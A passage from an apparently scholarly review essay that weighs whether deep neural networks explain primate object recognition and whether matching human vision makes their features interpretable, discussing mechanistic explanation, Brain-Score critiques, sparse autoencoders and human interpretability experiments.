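The prediction premise has good support within a narrow range. Yamins and colleagues' 2014 network captured about half of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, for images shown for a tenth of a second. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, think such figures understate how well the networks do, because one monkey's IT doesn't perfectly predict another's either. Relying on unpublished work, they take the correlation between animals to be about 0.8 and conclude that the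 networks explain about 87% of the variance by that standard. That percentage looks wrong, because a correlation of 0.70 divided by 0.8 is 0.875, and the share of variance is the square of that, about 77%. Cao and Yamins agree that the remaining gap matters.

A model can also predict something without capturing its cause. The Transmitter's *Trading places* uses the example of L-DOPA, which eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and also causes headaches in some patients. An algorithm could use the headaches to predict symptom relief, but treating the headaches would not change that relief. The essay treats a relation as causal if its predictions still hold after an intervention. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) borrows a simpler case from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the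 time on a mechanical clock, but we can learn nothing about springs and gears from its circuits.

The mapping premise rests on findings from several laboratories that early layers best predict V1, middle layers V4 and top layers IT. Networks trained only to recognise objects also develop early filters that resemble the preferred stimuli of V1 cells, which are small patches of stripes at a particular tilt. The non-hierarchical features that St-Yves and colleagues found are one exception to this pattern. Another is that in some of the best models on Brain-Score, the layer that best fits V2 comes after the one that best fits V4. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, attribute this to the small set of texture images that Brain-Score uses for the early areas. Colaço and colleagues cite a harder case, in which Sexton and Love (2022) replaced a network's own activity with recorded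 brain activity. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's categorisations only when the researchers mapped it to a high layer.

Kar and DiCarlo, who favour these models, also acknowledge that current mappings treat a layer as a pool of neurons from one area and do not specify how those neurons connect. Saying that layer five corresponds to V4 therefore means only that layer five predicts V4's responses best.

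The access premise is true of the network, but it is less useful than it seems. In the worst case, finding out which units drive a behaviour means silencing every combination of them, and 20 units already have more than a million combinations. The Transmitter also describes "localization illusions", in which an experiment ties a function to the wrong part of a network. More fundamentally, silencing a unit can reveal something about the cortex only if the unit has a counterpart there. The access premise therefore depends on the mapping premise holding for individual units, where the evidence for that mapping is weakest.

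### Three ideas of what an explanation is

Even if every premise held, the conclusion would need a definition of "explain", and philosophers of science offer several. The most influential in neuroscience is the causal-mechanistic account, which Carl Craver has done much to develop. It holds that an explanation identifies a system's parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. For example, describing how currents flow through channels in a neuron's membrane explains the spike. A curve fitted to the voltage would predict the spike's shape without explaining it, and Craver calls such a curve a phenomenal model.

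In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned this into a test for models, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes it in full. The model's variables must correspond to "components, activities, properties, and organizational features of the target mechanism", and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components. A model doesn't have to include every detail, but on a strict reading a standard CNN fails in many ways. Its units don't spike, it doesn't separate excitatory from inhibitory cells, and it has no feedback connections.

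On a rival account, a model can explain because it leaves out details. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that some "minimal models" explain by showing that many different systems behave alike for the same reason. A crude simulation of particles hopping around a grid can reproduce how real fluids flow, and the explanation is an account of why the differences between fluids don't matter. On this view, the ties between networks seem encouraging, since they suggest that brains and networks belong to one large class. But the ties alone don't explain why depth, wiring and training make so little difference, and the account still needs that explanation.

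Others connect explanation with understanding, and hold that even an inaccurate toy model can explain a system by giving people insight into its organising principles. Craver and Kaplan disagree, and argued in 2020 that a model can explain something even when people barely understand the model. The same network can therefore count as an explanation on one account and not on another, even though the known facts about the cortex are the same.

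### Loosening the fit between model and mechanism

Cao, a philosopher, and Yamins, the lead scientist of the 2014 study, accept the mechanistic ideal but think critics apply it at the wrong level of detail. Experimenters who average spikes over a tenth of a second have already decided that exact spike timing can be ignored, and a modeller who represents a neuron by its firing rate has made the same decision. Cao and Yamins therefore add two conditions to 3M and call the result 3M++.

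One condition is that the model must run, meaning that it produces the behaviour in question when given new images of the kind the animal sees. This rules out box-and-arrow diagrams. It also limits how much modellers can leave out, because a model with a single unit for each brain area couldn't recognise anything. The other condition, which underlies inter-animal transforms, is that the mapping from model to animal may be no looser than the one needed between two animals. Cao and Yamins can then defend the readout against the objection that it is only curve-fitting, since researchers need the same step to compare two monkeys.

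These conditions exclude some very accurate models. In one study, a seven-layer network learned to reproduce the input-output behavior of a detailed simulation of a single cortical cell, and it did well on held-out data. Cao and Yamins deny that it explains the cell, because its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell. They say the same of networks that predict how proteins fold, whose layers match neither the cell's protein-making machinery nor the forces that fold the chain. They do accept convolutional networks as mechanistic models of the ventral stream, though imperfect ones that will probably need feedback.

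The choice of transformation remains open. Cao and Yamins point out that the retina may allow a nearly one-to-one match between animals, while V4 and IT need something looser. Even in IT, an unrestricted weighted sum is too permissive, because it can change the share of cells that prefer faces, which a realistic model should get right. If the correct transformation is stricter than a weighted sum, the networks will face a harder test.

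Kar and DiCarlo reach a similar position from laboratory research. They look for "SMART" models, which are sensory-computable (they accept any image), mechanistic, anatomically referenced (each major component is permanently assigned to a part of the brain) and testable. The permanent assignment makes a wrong prediction count against the model, because researchers can't look for a better fit by choosing a new layer for each dataset.

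They also rank models by mechanistic detail. A type i model only reproduces behaviour. Type ii has modules that behave like brain areas, type iii simulates individual neurons and their connections across areas, and type iv adds cell types, cortical layers and the biophysics of synapses. They class today's networks as type iii in the review's main text, but their definition of SMART models limits current mappings to type ii. Type ii fits the evidence better, since nobody has matched the connections between units to the connections between neurons.

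Some critics doubt that predictive success can justify abstraction. *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* discusses a book by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who accepts that neuroscience has to simplify but warns against taking its simplifications literally. Network models, for instance, assume that neurons process information and that glia, the brain's other main cells, merely support them. Cao and Yamins would reply that every such assumption is provisional and that researchers can find the bad ones when a model fails to run or predict. That reply works for omissions that lower the score, but not when a model with the wrong parts scores as well as one with the right parts, as happened when Han and colleagues mistook a feedforward network for a recurrent one.

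### Another person's brain as the model

Suppose a laboratory records from the visual cortex of a volunteer, Ana, and fits a readout that predicts your visual cortex's responses to new images very well. Her V1 and V4 correspond to yours more exactly than any network's layers do. Suppose too that the laboratory could inspect and alter every part of her cortex, as researchers can to some extent with macaques. All three premises are then true. Does Ana's brain explain how yours recognises a cup?

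Ana's brain doesn't seem to explain yours, since anyone puzzled about your cortex would be just as puzzled about hers. Yet it passes 3M, because its parts correspond to yours, and it passes 3M++ almost by definition, because the comparison between individuals sets the standard for the mapping. One reply is that 3M applies to representations and a brain doesn't represent another brain, but scientists routinely use one animal as a model of another. Cao and Yamins have a better reply, since they also require a model to be intelligible, meaning that people can use it to work out how changing one thing would change another. Ana's brain fails that condition. But the condition must then apply to a network with millions of weights too, so a network needs more than a good mapping to count as an explanation.

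Studying Ana's brain would still be valuable. If researchers found a feedback loop in her V4 that helps her see half-hidden cups, they would have good reason to expect one in yours, because you share ancestry and your brains developed in the same way. That expectation doesn't depend on how well her neurons predict yours. The best networks in Höfling and colleagues' comparison could match another person's brain as predictors, but that is no reason to infer that they are wired as much like your V1 as Ana's V1 is.

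Researchers can inspect a network and alter it at will, but they have little independent reason to expect that what they find inside also holds for the cortex. The philosopher Emily Sullivan named this problem "link uncertainty" in 2022. She argued that weak evidence connecting a model to its target is often a bigger obstacle to understanding than the model's complexity. A network that detects skin cancer can help us understand the disease because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. For vision models, the link is usually a regression from a layer's activity to a neuron's firing rate. Colaço and colleagues use Sullivan's work to separate two complaints that critics often conflate, that nobody understands the network and that nobody understands why its activity should map onto the brain's.

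### Hard tasks and few solutions

If a network, Ana and you all process images in a similar way, there may be a common reason. In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins look for that reason in the task they all perform. Biologists often explain a trait by its function, and a network can be explained similarly by what it was trained to do. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field optimised a one-layer network to transmit natural images with as little activity as possible, and it developed filters like those of V1 cells. This suggests that V1 might have such cells because they transmit images with little activity. Cao and Yamins think that networks trained to recognise objects extend this kind of explanation to V4 and IT.

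Cao and Yamins base their argument on what they call the contravariance principle, the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it. Telling a circle from a square on a grey background is easy, and many networks can do it in unrelated ways. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories is hard, so the networks that manage it should have more in common with one another and with a monkey's visual system. They define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second, so the harder task cannot have more solutions.

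Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, and it is, but the conclusion people draw from it isn't, because a small set of solutions can still contain very different ones. Birds and bats both fly, though their wings are built differently. Cao and Yamins accept that there may be several distinct solutions and that evolution may have settled on one by accident or because development allowed nothing else. In such cases, we would learn little about the brain from a network trained on the task. The link between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the brain also fades among the most accurate networks, which is awkward for their view. They could answer that primate vision didn't evolve to distinguish a thousand ImageNet categories ever more finely. That may be right, but it means that a task has to be the right kind as well as hard.

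In 2026 Yamins and the computer scientist Aran Nayebi turned part of the principle into theorems. Linear predictivity cannot detect rotations of a layer's features, and the theorems address this limitation. Suppose two units in one network receive the inputs z₁ and z₂, while two units in a second network receive the same information in rotated form, as z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Before the cut at zero, a weighted sum converts either network's values into the other's. After the cut, the first network's outputs bend along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while the second's bend along the diagonals z₁ = −z₂ and z₁ = z₂. No weighted sum can move a bend to another line, so the conversion fails. If two networks match linearly at two successive layers, and the next layer uses the units, the units themselves must correspond.

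The theorem shows that if a layer has d units, and any network of that design needs at least m units to solve the task, then at least m/d of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 700, at least 70% must match. A harder task raises m, so more units must match. A second theorem shows that if two networks match linearly at their final layer, and neither has redundant units, then with rare exceptions their units match at every earlier layer too. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a resemblance between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable when both solve hard tasks economically.

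The theorems are mathematically sound, but applying them to brains requires further assumptions. Nobody knows whether brains have few redundant units, though Yamins and Nayebi suggest that saving energy would favour it. The "rare exceptions" are rare among all possible weights, but training doesn't sample those weights evenly. The second theorem assumes a match at the final layer, while real networks leave a good part of IT's responses unexplained. A version for imperfect matches allows the error to grow at each step backwards by a factor that Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated for real networks. If the error doubled at each of five steps, the squared error in their bound would grow about a thousandfold, and the guarantee could become useless. Their direct evidence comes mostly from comparing artificial networks with one another. For instance, copies of an AlexNet-like network trained from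 different random starts match closely before each cut at zero and less closely after it.

The principle also affects how to design experiments. Cao and Yamins advise against studying the simplest version of a task first, because a simple task has many solutions and so can't separate good models from bad ones. They recommend difficult, natural tasks from the start, which is nearly the opposite of what many psychologists would advise. Yamins and Nayebi add that researchers should spend less effort looking for the right measure of similarity, since the measures largely agree when tasks are hard.

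### Varying one factor at a time

Bowers and colleagues object to how researchers use the scores. Brain-Score and similar benchmarks average a model's results over images that differ in many ways at once. Bowers and colleagues call such tests prediction-based experiments and contrast them with controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one factor and checks whether the outcome changes as a hypothesis predicts.

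Their examples show how benchmarks discard information that the experimenters collected. The macaque recordings, made with objects at many sizes, positions and angles, could show how IT neurons deal with size, but Brain-Score reduces them to one number per model. Another dataset tests people on 17 altered versions of images, including line drawings, which reveal whether viewers rely on shape or on surface texture, but Brain-Score averages the 17 results. A third common image set contains faces, which share colours and textures as well as a shape. A model could therefore predict the responses of face-selective neurons from skin tones without representing the shape of a face.

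*Feature blindness* is a study of the kind they want. People and networks learned new categories in which an object's shape and some other feature both indicated the right answer, and were then tested on objects whose cues disagreed. Networks trained on ImageNet and then on 2,000 images of the new objects had learned both cues but followed the non-shape feature in this test. People mostly followed shape and overlooked many of the other features. An average score on ordinary images wouldn't have revealed this difference in how they had learned the categories. *Gloss perception* makes the related point that agreement on randomly chosen images tends to overstate how alike people and models are.

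*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accept the diagnosis and add that the problem is getting worse as networks grow larger and more accurate. They think better data and learning algorithms can fix it. James DiCarlo, Yamins and other supporters of Brain-Score object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative model that can process any image, and they propose adding more experiments to the shared benchmark. Tal Golan and colleagues argue that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks doesn't refute the approach.

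Golan and colleagues are right that no single experiment can refute every possible network. But deep networks are a language that can express almost anything, so only a particular model can be credited with explaining vision or faulted for failing to. DiCarlo and colleagues' proposal would help only if the benchmark reported each manipulation separately, because Bowers and colleagues object to averaging.

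Networks pass some controlled tests. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* responds to the challenge by varying the energy of images, roughly their contrast and variability. These changes can raise people's confidence without a matching rise in accuracy, and the networks showed the same pattern. The study also suggests that the stimulus itself may produce this pattern in any system that processes it. Passing a controlled test, like getting a high score, can therefore be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. It is more informative if a plausible rival model would fail the test.

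Controlled comparisons are also hard to run. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* warns that people and networks differ in so many respects at once that it can be almost impossible to attribute a difference to one cause. One solution is to build networks that differ from each other in a single respect, for instance by restricting some to small patches of the image.

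The advice to use hard natural tasks is compatible with the advice to vary one factor. Cao and Yamins say in a footnote that experiments should still be as well controlled as possible, provided that the core task is difficult and natural. An experimenter can keep the photographs and the thousand categories and change only the texture or only the distant background. Han and colleagues recommend critical stimuli, on which rival models disagree, and these would also meet both demands.

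### Which disagreements are real

Some of these disputes would disappear if the two sides defined their terms. Colaço and colleagues, whose team includes Craver, propose five guidelines for finding out which ones: define "explanation", say what the model is supposed to explain, say which of its features stand for features of the brain, treat explanation as a matter of degree, and say what has to be intelligible and to whom. Applied to the main disputes, they give this result:

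| Dispute | Guideline that applies | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a network without spikes or feedback explain anything? | Define "explanation" | Agreement on how much causal detail an explanation needs |
| Do failures on line drawings count against a model of IT responses? | Name the phenomenon | A clear statement of what the model is for |
| Do successive layers stand for successive areas? | Name the features that carry over to the brain | Experiments |
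| Is half of the explainable variation enough? | Treat explanation as a matter of degree | Nothing, because the threshold is arbitrary |
| Can an opaque network explain? | Say what must be intelligible, and to whom | Partly definitions, partly research on networks |

Kar and DiCarlo disagree with Craver about the word "understanding". They would count any model that accepts images and accurately predicts recognition behaviour as "a potential causal scientific understanding", while Craver would call a model that does only this a phenomenal model. But Kar and DiCarlo also say that a model of behaviour alone wouldn't satisfy most neuroscientists, themselves included, as an account of mechanism, so the two sides want much the same thing from a mechanistic model.

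The dispute about shape and texture is real but limited to particular networks and a particular question. A network that sorts objects by texture can't explain how people sort them by shape, though it might still explain part of how V4 responds to texture. Colaço and colleagues regard each model as a resource that may carry some explanatory information, much as diet explains part of a person's weight. This seems a sensible way to treat the ventral-stream networks. These networks show that a series of simple feedforward steps can recognise objects quickly and predict much of the neural firing along the way, which many neuroscientists had doubted.

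That result is a proof of possibility. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) examines what language models would need in order to provide a "how-actually" explanation, an account of how a system really works rather than how it could work. The distinction applies to vision too. The networks have given neuroscientists a strong account of how the ventral stream could recognise objects. To show that it actually works this way, researchers have to test the link between model and cortex by intervening in both. Kar and DiCarlo list direct perturbation of neurons among the tests still to come. For example, an experimenter could silence a patch of V4 in a monkey, switch off the matching units in the network, and check whether both begin to confuse the same objects.

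## Whether matching human vision makes a model explainable

A network could show how the ventral stream might recognise objects and still be impossible for people to interpret. Some researchers hope that matching human vision more closely will also solve this problem, because we should be able to understand what a model computes if it represents images as we do. Whether they are right depends partly on which aspects of human vision the model matches.

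### What a model can match

Alignment scores measure how well a model matches brain recordings. A model can also match people's judgements of similarity, which researchers usually test with the odd-one-out task. A person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. For the model, researchers compare the activations the three pictures produce in a late layer, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining picture as the model's choice. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture. Much of the human data comes from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, for which 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices.

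Finally, a model can match people in where they look. To measure this, researchers compare the parts of an image that most affect the model's decision with the parts that people attend to.

These matches don't go together reliably, so evidence of one can't simply stand in for evidence of another. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024), Jannis Ahlert and colleagues compared how various measures rank the same models. The ranking by odd-one-out choices agreed better with rankings by V1 scores than with rankings by IT scores or other behavioural tests. This is odd, since deciding that a starfish doesn't belong with a fox and a cat seems to have little to do with the edges that V1 detects.

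### Sharing a code without being able to describe it

A network can closely match human vision and still be as hard to explain as another person's visual cortex. Nobody can tell by introspection what their V4 neurons respond to or how those neurons combine signals from V2. Physiologists have had to study this with electrodes, and their account is still incomplete.

Even for real neurons, describing what a neuron responds to takes separate work from predicting its responses. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) started from networks that predict the responses of 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons in macaques, and remarked that "prediction does not yield interpretation". For each neuron, they used the network to find the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. A language model captioned these photographs and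 condensed the captions into a short hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. An image generator then drew new pictures from the hypothesis, and the team ran them through the network.

In V4, the pictures meant to excite a neuron pushed 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random photographs did so for about 10%. Pictures meant to suppress a neuron worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because fine patterns of light and dark are hard to describe in ordinary words. The team checked the descriptions against the network's predictions, so they still need testing in monkeys. They also cover only what a neuron responds to, not how that response arises.

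Matching human vision seems more likely to make a model understandable when the match is to similarity judgements. People judge similarity partly by categories they have words for, such as animals, tools and food. If a network's features group images in a similar way, a person looking at one of those features will often be able to name it. The same isn't true of V4 responses, or of where people look, since two viewers can look at the same spot and take in different properties of it. Even for similarity judgements, *Concept Alignment* (2024) cautions that a correspondence between representations doesn't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human-like way.

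### Sparse autoencoders

To find out whether people understand a network's features, researchers need features that each stand for one thing. Single units often don't. A layer may encode more properties than it has units, an idea known as superposition, so one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to untangle them. It takes the list of activities x that a layer produces for one image patch, expands it into a much longer list f in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds x from f:

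f = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Df + b.

W and D are tables of weights, b is an offset, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, D and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of D is a direction in the layer's activity, which researchers treat as a candidate feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies another version to vision transformers. This version sets negative entries to zero instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

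For example, suppose a layer with two units encodes "ear" as (1, 0), "wheel" as (0, 1) and "window" as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both ears and windows, so its activity alone is ambiguous. If the layer's activity is (0.7, 0.7) and the autoencoder may use only one feature, it will use "window", which rebuilds the activity exactly. "Ear" or "wheel" alone would recover only half of it.

Someone still has to name each of the autoencoder's features by looking at the images that activate it and working out what they have in common.

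### Asking 377 people where and what

Before sparse autoencoders became common in vision research, psychologists and computer scientists tested how well people could understand single units. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested units from nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it. Model size and training set size made no difference to how well people did, and the newest models seemed harder to understand than older ones.

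Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones that reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored at chance, 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, because they could often rule out one answer from the weakly activating images. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline, by about 27 points to 23.

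The team therefore designed two tasks with no wrong answers to eliminate. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that engineers adapt to many uses. CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. A sparse autoencoder for each model kept 38 features active per patch, out of 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others.

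To choose comparable features, the researchers picked one image for each of 559 broad classes in ImageNet and took the three features that contributed most to classifying that image. Each model therefore had 1,677 trials, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible, nine natural images that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those nine.

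In the localizability task, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active. A click at a point of average activity scores 0.5, and a click at the strongest point scores 1. If 70% of the pixels fall below the average and a participant clicks on a pixel stronger than 85% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.75. This scoring makes results comparable between features active in a tiny spot and features spread over half the image.

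In the semanticity task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated two scores from the text. Plausibility is the similarity, according to a CLIP model, between the description and the parts of the nine images where the feature is most active. Mismatched descriptions and images average 0.19, so the scores occupy a narrow range. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. After excluding participants who failed attention checks or the practice trials, the team had about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The median scores, with localizability out of 100 and confidence as an average, were:

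| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

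All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of the same size, on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they located those features least accurately and agreed on them least. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand a model's features, which matters because researchers have often presented DINOv2 as a model with readable features.

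CLIP was one of the models compared and was also used to score plausibility, but SigLIP's features still came last when six other image-text models, including a version of SigLIP, were used for scoring. The reliance on ImageNet is a more serious concern. The team used it to train the autoencoders, pick the images and decide which features mattered, which may favour networks that learned from labelled categories. The autoencoders also recovered only 71% to 90% of the variance in the models' activity, and a second autoencoder with a different random start found only about half of the same features in CLIP and DINOv3. Restricting the analysis to the stable features changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, and the two classifiers still ranked highest.

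### Which matches went with understanding

Colin and colleagues then looked for model properties that correlated with these scores. They measured coarse similarity, which concerns broad categories (is a buffalo more like a spider or like grass?), and fine similarity, which concerns distinctions within a category, such as two species of butterfly. They also measured how much the image regions important to each model overlapped with the regions people attend to, and how concentrated each model's features were within an image, which they call locality. The table gives rank correlations across the six models, where 1 means both measures put the models in the same order.

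| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to where people look | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine similarity, NIGHTS data | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity, Levels data | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS data | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity, Levels data | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

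This is roughly what we would expect if shared categories help people name features. Looking where people look, or judging butterflies as they do, didn't help.

The evidence is thin, though. With six models and no ties, an exact test requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 for significance at the 5% level. The 0.84 for coarse similarity is therefore borderline, although the paper's approximate test gives a p-value of 0.036. On the Levels data, the correlations with coarse similarity weren't significant by either test. Chance alone would make one or two of the 27 correlations in the main analysis look significant. Colin and colleagues point out that locality and coarse similarity may go together across these models, so either could be responsible for the correlations with explainability. They used no brain recordings.

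The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that a model's understandability is unrelated to its performance. None of the six correlations with image classification or segmentation was significant, but all were negative, and the one between plausibility and segmentation was −0.77. Six models are too few to rule out a trade-off of that size. DINOv3 is the best reason to doubt that the trade-off is inevitable. Its training explicitly promotes local features, and it scored almost nine points above DINOv2 on localizability and is still one of the most capable models in the set.

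### Teaching a network human categories

If coarse similarity makes a model's features easier to understand, then changing which images it represents as similar should change how well people understand it. Engineers can already change these similarities. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a model's size and architecture hardly affect its match to human similarity judgements, while its training data and objective matter much more. They also found that a simple linear transformation of a network's representation, learned from human choices, improved the match considerably.

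Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, built on this. The THINGS choices cover too few images to retrain a large network safely, so the team first made a "teacher". They froze a version of SigLIP and fitted a transformation x′ = Wx + b to its output so that its odd-one-out choices and uncertainty resembled people's. A penalty kept W close to a uniform scaling, which preserved the fine distinctions the network had already learned. The teacher chose the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time, against an estimated ceiling of 66.7%. The team then used it to label ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures and fine-tuned other networks on those labels.

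To test the result at different levels, they collected new human judgements, the Levels dataset that Colin and colleagues later used. On coarse comparisons, the networks agreed with people 36% to 57% of the time before fine-tuning, where guessing gives 33%, and 66% to 69% afterwards. People agreed with one another only 62% of the time. The networks could exceed that rate because their choices were compared with the majority vote, which is steadier than any one person. Fine comparisons improved less. The networks also became uncertain about the coarse triplets that took people longest to decide, which they had hardly been before. A standard classifier had placed pictures of lizards near pictures of plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, and fine-tuning moved them towards other animals.

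Muttenthaler and colleagues present the method as a step towards more "interpretable" systems. Their experiments measure agreement with people, learning from few examples and robustness to unusual images, and all three generally improved. None of these measures whether people find the features easier to understand. Running the localizability and semanticity tasks on the same network before and after fine-tuning would test that directly.

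Such a test would also help resolve a conflict between the two studies. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, a ViT-B classifier did worst on coarse comparisons before fine-tuning, and DINOv2 did best. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, ViT-B had the most understandable features and DINOv2 nearly the least. If the coarse scores had ranked those two models the same way in both studies, coarse similarity would have correlated negatively with localizability. Different versions of the models, or a different way of reading out their representations, could account for this. Either way, coarse similarity, the most promising predictor of understanding, depends on details of how researchers measure it.

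### Features that only look familiar

People can also agree on a name for a feature and be wrong about it. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) treated the classifier VGG-16 as a participant in the odd-one-out task and generated 20 million choices from it. They extracted 70 dimensions from these choices and, separately, 68 from the 4.7 million human ones. Each dimension gives every image a weight of zero or more, and together the weights predict which picture is the odd one out.

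Many of the network's dimensions grouped things in familiar ways, some by category, such as food, technology or household things, and others by appearance, such as round, green or tube-shaped things. But the human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, while a much larger share of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias. Two raters also found the network's dimensions less interpretable overall, although they labelled only one more of them unclear, six (about 9%) compared with five (about 7%) of the human dimensions.

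Mahner and colleagues then tested whether the labels were accurate. They used an image generator to create pictures that scored as high as possible on a given dimension, and the pictures fitted the labels. Changing colours, shapes and backgrounds also had mostly the expected effects. But in a direct comparison, the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than a dimension that stands for one property should be. A label such as "food" may accurately describe a dimension's top-scoring pictures but not the dimension itself. The semanticity task has the same weakness, because participants see only images that activate a feature strongly.

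*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting understanding with brain data. The researchers extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 models and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Volunteers then looked at the 64 top images for 1,059 of these dimensions and said whether the images shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. They could make no sense of 78% of the dimensions that rarely recurred, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. About 80% of the most widely shared dimensions involved meaning.

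Models with more of these shared dimensions also predicted macaque IT activity and human similarity judgements better. This fits Chen and Bonner's finding that the dimensions most networks share match human fMRI best. It is the most encouraging result for the idea that matching the brain makes a model easier to understand, but it is a correlation between models, and nobody showed that improving a model's match with IT makes its dimensions clearer. The unshared dimensions contributed as much to a model's overall similarity structure as the shared ones did (the correlation between sharing and contribution was 0.01). So a model could predict IT well through dimensions people understand while much of its representation remained obscure.

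### The missing experiment with brain data

Several groups train networks on brain recordings. *Monkey upload* describes a CNN whose internal representations were trained to resemble those of the macaque visual system at several stages, to make the network more robust. Earlier work with V1 alone mostly reported gains in accuracy and in resistance to corrupted or deliberately misleading images. But no published study seems to have tested directly whether training on brain data makes a network's features easier for people to understand. Colin and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to examine even how ease of understanding relates to human similarity judgements.

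The experiment looks feasible. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a network on IT recordings and a second copy on the same recordings with the images shuffled, which would give it equal extra training but no usable information about the brain. They could then fit several sparse autoencoders to each copy and run the localizability and semanticity tasks. If only the first copy improved, the improvement would be due to the brain data. The result could depend on the brain area, since IT's broad categories are easier to put into words than V1's patterns of light and dark.

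Other methods link readable features to the brain but do not test whether matching the brain made those features readable. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) assigns autoencoder features to individual fMRI voxels, which could tell researchers what a voxel responds to if the features are already clear.

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) puts readability first. An automated search wrote a program that predicts human fMRI responses to images, and its predictions improved steadily over 600 rounds. The final program has 865 lines and produces 9,996 features from 14 explicit computations, such as measures of local shading and edge strength. People can read it because of the operations it uses, regardless of how well it predicts brain responses. But a readout that uses all of those features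 has thousands of weights for each voxel, so reading the program only partly explains a prediction.

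## Small models of single neurons

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools look for readable parts inside a large network without changing it. Another approach is to give each neuron its own network and shrink that network until a person can follow every step, as long as it still predicts the neuron's responses. The classic small model, the linear-nonlinear model, multiplies the image by a single filter (a grid of weights), adds up the products and passes the total through a simple curve. This works well in the retina and captures part of what V1 neurons do, but it fails in V4 and IT. CNNs do better there but use hundreds of filters. In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) compressed CNNs to get a short list of filters for each neuron.

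### Compressing a model of V4

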